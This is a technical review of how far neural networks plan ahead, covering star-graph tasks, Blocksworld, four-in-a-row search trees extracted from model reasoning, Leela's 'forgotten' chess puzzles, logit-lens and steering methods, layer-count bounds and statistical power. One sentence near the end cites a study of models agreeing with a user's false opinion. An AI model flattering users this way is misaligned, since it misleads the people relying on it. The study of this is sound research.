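The same models did far worse on random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes. They could name a neighbour of a given node at least 99% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. They were close to chance when asked whether a node was exactly three steps away. To answer these questions, a model has to combine the neighbours of several nodes and exclude any that it could reach by a shorter route. Star graphs remove this difficulty because each branch is a single line, so a horizon of seven steps on a star graph does not mean that a model can look seven steps ahead in a more tangled problem.

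Models also reason less deeply with facts from memory than with facts in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues' main models knew every fact separately, but combined two facts 37% to 64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports similar results for Gemini 3 Pro, which correctly answered 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact ones.

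### Stacking blocks and finding checkmates

Blocksworld, a popular test of planning, is a puzzle in which the solver moves one block at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), frontier models have solved puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and valid plans have been as long as 1,194 steps.

The models don't need to look a thousand steps ahead to solve these puzzles. A solver can complete any of them by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Each move follows from the current position and the goal, so this method needs almost no look-ahead. As with the zig-zag Sokoban levels, a solution can be much longer than any plan behind it. The models could also write out their reasoning, so these results can't support any conclusion about latent planning.

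Familiarity can also raise the scores. Blocksworld has been a standard exercise for decades, so a model may recognise it and recall how to solve it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests for this by replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones, so that "stack" becomes "act3". *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) did the same with several kinds of planning problem. Renaming cut the number of problems GPT-5 solved from 205 to 152, and the number the older GPT-4.1 solved from 20 to 0, so the models relied partly on familiar words. But a solver can still use the simple strategy of putting every block on the table, whatever the actions are called. Asking for the *shortest* plan is a better test of look-ahead, because the solver must then work out which blocks it can avoid moving twice.

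In chess, a mate in five takes nine plies, and there may be only one first move that forces it. But a player can often find that move without calculating the rest, because sacrifices and checks near the enemy king tend to be right in puzzles. Random legal moves are therefore too weak a baseline, and first moves alone can greatly overstate the horizon. On composed problems, Leela's low estimates of its winning chances suggest that it had not found most of the mates, even though its first moves alone would imply a horizon of at least nine plies.

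A fairer chess test would use pairs of nearly identical positions whose best moves differ because of a detail that matters only at a chosen ply. A player who doesn't look that far ahead would tend to choose the same move in both, and so would get no more than half of the positions right. Star graphs already have this property, since changing the target changes only the answer. The altered boards that Jenner and colleagues made for Leela come close, but the researchers kept only boards on which Leela's preferred move changed, so the boards can't show how often Leela would detect such a detail. A tester would have to choose the pairs with a conventional chess engine before seeing any of the network's moves.

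## Can planning depth be inferred from a model's moves and written reasoning in games?

Puzzles of known depth show how far a model can look ahead when the task demands it, but not how far it looks in an ordinary game, where the depth a good move requires changes from turn to turn. Psychologists have the same problem with human players, whose plans they cannot read from activations. They write a program that searches to a limited depth, adjust it until it predicts a person's moves as well as possible, and take the adjusted program's depth as an estimate of the person's. This method needs only a record of moves, so it could work on networks too. When language models reason in writing, the text is further evidence because it includes the moves they consider.

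### Fitting a search program to a player

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins.

Their program scores a position with an evaluation function, a formula based only on the pieces on the board. It adds points for pieces near the centre and for lines of two, three and four pieces, and subtracts points for the opponent's. The program then builds a tree of possible continuations. At each stage it extends the principal variation, the sequence of moves that currently seems best for both sides, and drops moves that score far below the best one. It works back from the ends of the sequences by *minimax*, which assumes that each player will choose their own best move. After every extension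 it stops with a fixed probability. To reproduce human mistakes, it also leaves out some patterns at random and adds noise to its scores.

The program has ten adjustable parameters, including the weight of each pattern and the probability of stopping. For each person, van Opheusden and colleagues looked for the values that made that person's moves most probable. They then ran the fitted program on 5,482 positions and took the average length of its principal variation as the person's planning depth.

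Among 40 people who played each other, the program predicted 40.8% of the moves that were not used to fit it. In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, and their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Estimated depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app, and it was greater when players had more time per move.

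The estimates mostly fell between four and six plies, which may be too high. Because the program stops at random, it often keeps searching after it has settled on a move. A version that stops when its choice is unlikely to change gives lower depths, but the moves alone don't determine how soon it should stop. Estimated depth still increased with practice across a range of stopping thresholds. The study is therefore better evidence that people plan further ahead as they improve than that they plan six plies ahead.

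### Two depths, one move

Suppose the opponent has three pieces in a line with an empty square at the end. The player to move can build a pair elsewhere (move A) or block the line (move B). A simple evaluation adds 100 points for four in a line and 3 for a pair, and subtracts the same amounts when the opponent has them. A better evaluation also subtracts 20 points if the opponent has an open line of three.

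After move A, the opponent's best reply completes the line, which the simple evaluation scores at 3 − 100 = −97. After move B, the opponent's best reply only builds a pair, for a score of −3.

| Player | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one ply ahead, simple evaluation | 3 | 0 | A |
| Looks two plies ahead, simple evaluation | −97 | −3 | B |
| Looks one ply ahead, better evaluation | 3 − 20 = −17 | 0 | B |

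The player with the better evaluation blocks the line without considering the opponent's reply. Someone who saw only the move could not tell whether the player had looked one ply ahead or two.

Collecting more positions doesn't necessarily reveal how far ahead a player searches, because players who search to different depths can choose the same move in every position. Let h(s) be the evaluation of a position s, and let Vₙ(s) be the value that s gets from a search n plies further that uses h at the end. A player who searches n + 1 plies chooses the move that leads to the position with the highest Vₙ(s). A player who looks only one ply ahead but evaluates positions with Vₙ instead of h makes the same choice. In the extreme case, a lookup table of perfect moves can match an exhaustive search without looking ahead at all.

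Researchers can therefore infer depth from moves only if they restrict the program's evaluation function, and a wrong restriction can bias the estimate in either direction. If the player recognises useful patterns that the program lacks, the program may need extra search to match the player's moves, which makes the estimate too deep. If the program's evaluation is richer than the player's, the program may use patterns to match moves that the player found by looking ahead, which makes the estimate too shallow.

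Van Opheusden and colleagues checked that their method does not confuse depth with the weights of the patterns they included, but they cannot rule out that people use other patterns. Estimated depth was still related to playing strength in all 22 versions of the program in which they could test this.

The method can work very well when the researcher knows how the player evaluates positions. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, simulated maze agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and recovered these depths almost perfectly from the agents' routes. They knew how the agents evaluated positions because they had built them. For human chess, they had to learn the evaluation from games. The amount of search they inferred, measured in positions examined rather than plies, rose with players' ratings and with the time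 available. But their fitted model predicted only about 44% of moves, compared with 42% for a network that imitated people without searching. Search therefore explained few of the moves, so the estimate depends on a small part of the data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning depth vary from moment to moment. For people crossing a simulated road, this raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 54.9% to 64.7%. But each planner adds a learned estimate of what lies beyond its cutoff, so even the two-step planner can account for distant events. In a second task, overtaking on a highway, the model included only depths of 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, so it could not have identified a driver who looked five steps ahead.

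### Trees from written reasoning

Researchers have to guess at a person's search tree. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to recover language models' search trees from what the models write before they move. They held a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and each pair played four games. They chose this game partly because models have probably seen much less of it in training than of chess. Full reasoning was available for only 14 models, which produced 9,696 usable records.

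GPT-5 then turned each record into a tree, with instructions to include only moves that the model had named. If a model wrote that it could play (2,4) and that the opponent might answer at (1,3) or (2,2), the tree got one branch with two replies. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5's trees with 140 made by hand. Maximum depth matched in 98.6% of cases, and three quarters of the trees were identical. GPT-5 recovered 97% of the moves at the first ply and 84% at the fourth, and it added wrong moves about as often as it missed real ones. The extraction therefore probably did not make the trees look much shallower than they were.

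The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models search less deeply than people, whose estimated depth in this game is four to six plies. The comparison is weak because the human figure comes from a program fitted to people's moves, and may be too high, while the figure for language models counts moves in their written reasoning. It would be fairer to fit the same program to the language models' moves, or to ask people to think aloud and extract their search trees in the same way. The tournament also did not include today's strongest models.

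Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, wrote larger trees and won more at a higher effort setting. Across models, breadth (the number of first moves considered) predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025), but depth did not once the researchers controlled for breadth (p = 0.82). The regression could easily have missed a real effect of depth, because there were so few models and depth and breadth were correlated.

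Evidence from chess gives some support for the importance of breadth. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) taught small language models to write out lines of play before moving, then trained them on puzzles by reinforcement learning. In the two training runs whose trees of moves they analysed, the trees became broader and the moves in them improved, while maximum depth stayed roughly the same. But the models had first learned to write trees by copying examples, so the depth may partly reflect those examples.

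### Do the deep positions affect the move?

Chen and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared rules for turning a written tree into a move. All the rules used an evaluation like van Opheusden and colleagues', with weights fitted to each language model. The full-tree rule scores the end of every written line and works back by minimax. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. A discount rule mixes them. When the opponent is to move in position s, it gives

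V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′),

where the minimum is over the written replies s′. It takes the maximum instead when the model itself is to move. With γ = 0 this is the myopic rule, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree rule. In the earlier example, the simple evaluation with γ = 0.1 gives move A a value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−97) = −7 and move B a value of −0.3. Even a small weight on the reply is enough to avoid the blunder.

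The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one rule was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general set of patterns, it was zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three, so deeper positions may have had some influence on those three.

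But the myopic rule is a one-ply search with a good evaluation, like the last player in the table. It can give a large separate weight to the opponent's open lines of three, and the language models that seemed to weight the opponent's threats most heavily also won most often. A model that worked out the losing reply and blocked it would look the same as one that recognised the pattern. The full-tree rule is also at a disadvantage because it treats the written replies as the only possible ones. If a model writes down one harmless reply and considers a dangerous one without naming it, minimax will score the move too highly.

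In the second test, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose a move again from what remained, without further reasoning. Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. The researchers then also deleted everything about one candidate move and put some of those paragraphs back. The table shows how often each model's move changed.

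| What they deleted, besides the final decision | For the chosen move | For the rejected move with the longest analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All but paragraphs that name only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that name only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

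The written reasoning clearly affects the move, but deleting nearly all the analysis of later plies hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the models make little direct use of those later positions in their final choice.

This result is much weaker evidence that the deep analysis played no part. A paragraph that names only a first move may also contain the model's verdict on it, such as that (2,4) looks strong. The model wrote that verdict after working through the replies, so deleting the replies afterwards doesn't remove their effect on it. The opening paragraphs, where models often scan the board for threats, also stayed in place throughout. A better test would change a deep position while the model is still reasoning, for instance by inserting a winning reply for the opponent, and then let the model continue. If its verdict and move did not change, the case for myopia would be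 much stronger.

### What written trees leave out and what they add

A written tree can understate how far ahead a model plans. Language models can follow several linked steps without writing anything, as the star-graph tests showed, so a model may reject a move because of a reply it never mentions. Chen and colleagues' trees also omit some look-ahead that the model does write down. Every line in them starts with one of the model's own moves, so a threat the model notices while describing the board adds no depth. An average depth of 1.00 means that a model wrote down only its own candidate moves, but it may still have considered the replies.

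A written tree can also make the horizon look too long, because a model can write analysis that has no bearing on its choice. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, give examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained to play noughts and crosses. In one position, the model wrote that only one square was empty when six were, yet it chose an optimal move. This could have been luck, since four of the six squares avoid a forced loss.

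In another position, the model was playing O with two empty squares left, and X was going to win whichever one O took. The model wrote that if it took the square on the right, X would have to block in the centre, and the model would then win. But X already had a piece in the centre. Nagar and Tan record the move as optimal, as either move would have been, since both lost. Counting the plies in this reasoning would give a plan at least two plies deep, but the plan was impossible on the actual board and could not have improved the move.

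## Can a network find the right line and still play another move?

A network that fails a five-ply puzzle may not have looked five plies ahead, or it may have found the winning line and then played something else. The network's answer can't distinguish these cases, and neither could the original experiments on Leela, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read a move from each of Leela's layers and found puzzles that earlier layers solved but the complete network got wrong. In an expanded version of the study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on these failures.

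### Reading a move from every layer

Their method adapts the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced for the language model GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Each layer of GPT-2 adds something to the activations it receives, and an output step turns the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. Let h be the activations after some middle layer and W the weights of the output step. Apart from a rescaling, the logit lens computes

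softmax(Wh),

which is the prediction GPT-2 would make if all the later layers added nothing. These early guesses often made sense, and they gradually approached the final prediction.

The lens has to be adapted for Leela, which rescales its activations inside every layer. Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of the later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the part of Leela that normally chooses the move. Unlike a probe, this lens has no trained weights of its own, so it cannot have learned to solve the puzzle. Some researchers train a decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, but that would tend to hide disagreements between earlier layers and the final output.

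When Sandmann and colleagues made Leela's layers play each other, deeper layers were generally stronger. The last three layers raised the Elo rating from 1,117 to 2,268. But the middle layers ranked the moves very differently from the final layer, so the later layers do not simply strengthen an early choice.

### A checkmate that Leela drops

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probability (%) of this move and its main alternatives at several layers, numbered from 0 to 14.

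| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7 | 47.9 | 59.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 13.3 |

Leela ends up moving the queen to c8, which leaves Black almost five pawns worse off by a conventional engine's estimate.

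Four queen captures share 98% of the probability at layer 0, so the first layer probably just favours captures, and the high probability there is not evidence of look-ahead. The rise at layer 12 is better evidence, because that layer contains L12H12, the attention head that can carry information from the third ply back to the first. When Sandmann and colleagues cut that single link, the final probability of the mating move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Information about the later move was therefore still raising the probability of the right first move in the output, but not enough for the network to play it.

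### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move is the network's top choice at an earlier layer but not in the output. They filtered about 900,000 puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, keeping hard ones with an obvious reply. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the game reached that move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones.

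| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for the third ply | up to 79% | 90% |
| Correct move is the top choice at layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Median probability of the correct move at layer 13 | 26% | 47% |
| Median probability of the correct move in the output | 16% | 80% |
| Leela's average estimate of its winning chances | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| The same estimate after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

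Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which take three plies. Leela looks three plies ahead in many puzzles it solves, so a short horizon doesn't obviously explain these failures.

The lower probe accuracy could mean that Leela represents the third ply less often in forgotten puzzles. But probes trained on a random network also did worse on these puzzles, so their third ply may simply be harder to predict. The forgotten set is also much smaller, leaving less data for training a probe.

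In forgotten puzzles, patching and ablation gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles. Patching the third ply's landing square had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Cutting the link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, that one link mattered more than the head's other 4,095 links combined.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network loses the correct move at the very end. The move still ranks first just before the last layer's feed-forward step, which follows the attention heads and processes each square separately.

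The last layer isn't harmful overall, since the percentages in the table imply that it corrected the move in about 5,500 of the solved puzzles and lost a correct move in about 3,800 of the forgotten ones. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, but they tested the causes in only one.

### A late preference for safe play

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. Such moves usually make sense in ordinary games but can be wrong in puzzles.

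To measure the preference, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine that scores features such as king safety separately. If a layer gives move m the probability π(m), and m changes the score for some feature by Δ(m), the layer's preference for that feature is

Σ π(m) Δ(m),

summed over all legal moves. Suppose one move improves the safety of the player's king by 20 points and the only other move worsens it by 60. A layer that gives each move 50% has a preference of −20, while one that gives the safer move 90% has a preference of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12.

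In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Their preference for creating threats and exposing the enemy king declined. These averages fit the proposed explanation but don't show that this shift causes the wrong answers.

For this, Sandmann and colleagues used steering. They calculated which change to the activations at a given layer would most increase the final preference for a feature, and averaged that change over positions from ordinary games. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector at all 64 squares. The best setting weakened Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It acted at layer 13, just before the final layer, and changed the activations by half their average size.

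Steering with this setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were also used to choose the setting. Leela had failed every puzzle in that set, so steering could not make its results there worse. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela normally solved 88.6%, and steering raised this to 92.4% on puzzles that were not used to choose the strength. With the best setting, Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random vectors helped much less, so the improvement was not a general effect of disturbing the network.

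### Had Leela computed the line?

The steering result has a weakness, because the best setting in the general set recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. By these percentages, about 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles came from this latter group. Nearly all the solutions in the forgotten set are forcing moves, so steering the network towards bold play could produce some correct answers without any calculated line behind them.

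Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety features only mark captures, checks and similar moves. Three of the four features steered Leela better than expected from how well they identify such moves. This suggests that risk matters beyond the type of move, but not that Leela had already worked out the continuation.

The puzzles that no layer solved are also an imperfect comparison, because the lens can miss information. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma", but the lens showed no sign of it until the last few layers. Leela may likewise have represented the winning line in some of the puzzles that no layer appeared to solve.

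A second problem is that the lens can show the right move by luck, because it takes 15 readings before the final output, one from the input and one from each of the first 14 layers. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of showing the right move by luck, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, of puzzles. Neighbouring layers usually agree, so the real figure would be lower, but luck probably explains some of the forgotten puzzles.

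The patching results partly answer this question. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the third ply's square lowered the probability of the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test, 85.9% met this criterion, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This shows that information about the third ply affects the final probability of the correct move, but not that this information had earlier made that move the network's top choice.

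A further test used the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. When the link in L12H12 was cut, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other links were cut instead and 5.8% when only the strongest other link was cut. Cutting the matching link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

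When look-ahead was not required to be present, 3,781 puzzles had the correct move on top at layer 13. Cutting both links removed the move from the top in 32.2% of them, compared with 8.4% for the control. The difference is about 900 puzzles, or a tenth of the whole forgotten set. This is the strongest evidence that look-ahead had produced an answer that Leela then dropped. The true number is probably higher, because the information can travel by other routes.

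Steering seems mostly to have kept Leela from losing the correct move in the late layers, though it might also have helped Leela find lines that it would otherwise have missed. In one experiment, steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the correct move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer.

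Leela's low estimate of its winning chances, 21.6%, is what one would expect whether or not its middle layers had found the win. Leela is trained to make this estimate from games in which it follows its own move preferences, so a winning move that it is unlikely to play should raise the estimate only a little. Sandmann and colleagues averaged Leela's estimates after each legal move, weighted by the probability of playing that move, and got 23.0%, close to the original estimate.

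They also ruled out the possibility that Leela's training would have rewarded the wrong answers. Leela learns to match the moves that an external search ranks highest. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, its top choice was the correct move in 99.4% of them. The wrong answers must therefore come from how the network generalises. A preference for safety that works in most training games would explain them.

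### Similar losses in language models

Language models can also lose a correct answer in their late layers, although the known examples don't involve planning. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) examined models whose prompts contained incorrectly labelled examples. Removing the late attention heads improved accuracy almost as much as stopping the computation early, while removing the late feed-forward steps helped much less. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models miscounted the letters in a word even though probes could read the correct count. The main cause was the last layer's feed-forward step, as in Leela.

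The pattern doesn't hold in every model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used the logit lens on models that agreed with a user's false opinion. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the signal for the correct answer peaked in the middle layers and then weakened. In a model with 80 layers, the signal was strongest at the end.

### Varying the cost of the right move

In a forgotten mate in two, the encoded and used horizons can both reach the third ply even though the puzzle counts as a failure at that depth. The solved depth can fall below both horizons if many of the correct moves in a test look dangerous. Fine-tuning can raise a low score by teaching a network to look further ahead, but steering seems to have raised Leela's score mainly by changing which move it chose at the end.

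A test of planning depth should therefore vary the apparent loss from the correct move independently of the number of steps. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) did something similar with people in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. Participants planned two to eight choices and won or lost money at each one. One possible loss was much larger than the others, at 70, 100 or 140 depending on the group. In the 140 group, people could always avoid the large loss without doing worse overall. In the other groups, the best route sometimes included the large loss, but people still tended to avoid it.

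The effect also depended on the length of the problem. In the group whose large loss was smallest, people accepted that loss to reach a bigger reward in a three-choice problem, but tended to avoid it when the same three choices came at the end of a five-choice problem. A tester who used only the longer problem might have concluded that people can't plan through those three choices.

Huys and colleagues best explained people's choices with a model in which people often stop evaluating a route when they reach a large loss. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* replicated this finding. If the model is right, these people often did not look past the loss, whereas Leela apparently looked past the sacrifice and still rejected it. A network that stopped at the sacrifice would fail the same puzzles as one that looked past it and rejected it. Varying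 the size of the sacrifice can therefore show that risk affects the score, but only evidence from inside the network can show whether look-ahead stopped.

In chess, a tester could compare mates in two that begin with a quiet move, a pawn sacrifice or a queen sacrifice. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) measures counter-intuitiveness more finely by comparing an engine's evaluation of a move after a shallow search with its evaluation after a deep one. A move is counter-intuitive if it looks bad in the shallow search and good in the deep one. But the gap between the two evaluations also tends to reflect how far ahead one must look to see the point of the move, so the tester would have to keep the length of the line fixed.

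If accuracy falls as the sacrifice gets larger, puzzles with small sacrifices give a better estimate of how many steps ahead the network can look. These puzzles may also be easier to solve by recognizing a familiar pattern, so each should be paired with a nearly identical position in which the same move fails. Star graphs avoid the problem with sacrifices because no branch looks more dangerous than another.

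## Can any test show that a network looks no further than a given depth?

Leela's forgotten checkmates show that failing a deep puzzle is only weak evidence that a network looks just a few moves ahead. An upper bound needs stronger support, such as an architecture that makes longer look-ahead impossible, or a negative result from a test that reliably detects longer look-ahead.

### What the number of layers rules out

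If a network can follow only one edge of a graph per layer, 15 layers, the number in Leela, allow at most 15 steps. If it can double the distance at every layer, 15 layers allow up to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Only the first limit would be informative, because the second rules out almost nothing.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a six-layer network that seems at first to follow one edge per layer. They trained it to write the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a chosen leaf, and it got 99.7% of 15,000 new trees exactly right. The first layer attaches each edge's starting node to its end node. The later layers can then start at the goal and move up one node each, so the network climbs as many as five edges in one forward pass. To check this, the researchers replaced the output of each layer's attention head with its output on a different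 tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. For paths of up to five edges, the network did almost as well as before.

The network climbs from other nodes at the same time as it climbs from the goal, so someone who studied only the climb from the goal would underestimate its horizon, putting it at five edges. The network stores the other partial paths at tokens it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas, and can then join one of them to the path from the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these tokens, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four edges and hardly changed on paths of five, but it fell sharply on longer paths. Five edges is therefore the limit of one mechanism, not of the whole network. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network also went far beyond one edge per layer, solving twenty-step puzzles.

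Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that looks strictly sequential. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" has a "b" after it, and the "b" before that one has a "c" after it, so two hops lead to "c". They proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can make k hops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In their trained networks, each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops. Networks with four layers made four hops, and networks with six layers made 16, the most they tested.

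These results show what a network can do, but an upper bound requires a proof that it can do no more. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves both a capability and a limit for a simplified transformer that decides whether two nodes are connected. With L layers, it can be right about every graph whose connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ edges apart. If none of its weights is negative, it must fail on some graph where two connected nodes are 3ᴸ + 1 edges apart.

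The distance triples rather than doubles because a node can copy the record of any node whose record overlaps with its own. If each record covers r edges, that other node may be 2r edges away, and its record reaches r edges further.

Trained networks matched the theory. Those with two layers were at least 99% accurate up to nine edges and unreliable beyond that, while those with three layers reached 27. An ordinary two-layer transformer also stopped at nine. The layer count gives a useful limit for networks this small, but the table shows that it is of little use for networks with 15 layers.

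| Task or method | Greatest distance with L layers | With 15 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing one edge per layer (Brinkmann and colleagues) | L − 1 | 14 |
| Checking whether a goal is within reach before each move (*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*) | 1 + 2ᴸ⁻³ | 4,097 |
| Hopping through a string (Sanford and colleagues) | 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 | 16,383 |
| Deciding whether nodes are connected (Ye and colleagues) | 3ᴸ | 14,348,907 |

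Only the last row has a matching impossibility proof. A construction that reaches a small distance doesn't rule out another that reaches further. For example, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that d layers can solve connectivity on graphs of up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. For 15 layers this is less than one node, though much shallower networks solve the task on real graphs.

General impossibility results hardly apply to real networks. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence if the product of the number of heads, the width and the bits of precision is at most n^(1/2⁴ᴸ), where n is the length of the input. For a two-layer network with one head, a width of 128 and 16-bit numbers, that product is 2,048, so the theorem would apply only if the input had at least 2,048²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with 848 digits. According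 to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), proofs for several layers have so far needed either restricted attention patterns or a more complex task.

It is also unclear which rule applies to chess. Doubling works in these graph tasks because the input lists every edge, so the network can work on a distant part of the path before the near part. In chess, the later positions aren't in the input, and the network may have to work out the early moves first. That could bring the limit closer to one ply per layer, but none of these theorems shows that it does.

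### Recurrence and written steps

A recurrent network can reuse its layers, so its layer count sets no fixed limit on how far ahead it can look. The DRC, for example, makes nine layer computations before its first move and more than 1,100 after 128 thinking steps. Its fading memory can still limit how far it looks, as in the zig-zag levels, but that limit came from training, not from the architecture.

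Recurrence helps much less if the network reads each part of the input only once. Sanford and colleagues show that such a network needs either k layers or a very large width to make k hops, because it cannot go back to an earlier part of the string. The DRC receives the whole board at every pass, so this limit does not apply to it.

Language models gain extra sequential steps only by writing tokens. Within a transformer, information at one layer can move only to higher layers, at the same token or later ones. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, as the commas did for the path-finding network, but does not add sequential steps. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so information can pass through the layers again. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines a one-layer transformer that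 finds a path through a tree by writing the route from the goal back to the root and then reversing it. An upper bound on a language model's planning depth should therefore state how many tokens the model could write before choosing.

### "Not significant" and "negligible"

When the architecture doesn't settle the question, researchers must rely on negative results. Suppose a researcher patches the landing square of a distant ply and measures how far the log odds of the correct first move fall, and that this effect varies between puzzles with a standard deviation of 1. With n puzzles, the standard error of the average is 1/√n. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The table also includes a probe whose baseline accuracy is exactly 15%.

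| | 50 puzzles | 2,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest patching effect detected 80% of the time | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| What that effect does to a move at 50% | Falls to 40% | Falls to 48% |
| Smallest gain in probe accuracy detected 80% of the time | 15 points | 2.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval if the measured patching effect is 0.10 | −0.18 to 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

With 50 puzzles, a measured effect of 0.10 is not statistically significant because its confidence interval includes zero. But the interval also includes 0.38, so the result cannot show that the distant ply has no influence.

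To show that an effect is negligible, the researcher must first decide how large an effect would matter, say 0.2. The usual test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. With 50 puzzles, the interval extends 0.23 on each side of the measured effect, so the effect could not pass the test even if it were measured at zero. If the true effect is zero, about 215 puzzles give an 80% chance of passing. With 2,000 puzzles, a measured effect of 0.10 is both statistically significant and negligible by this standard.

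Ma and Rui's probes failed to beat a word-frequency baseline when predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, but the test used only 200 sequences. If each sequence supplied one prediction and the baseline was 20% accurate, the test would often miss an improvement of less than about eight percentage points.

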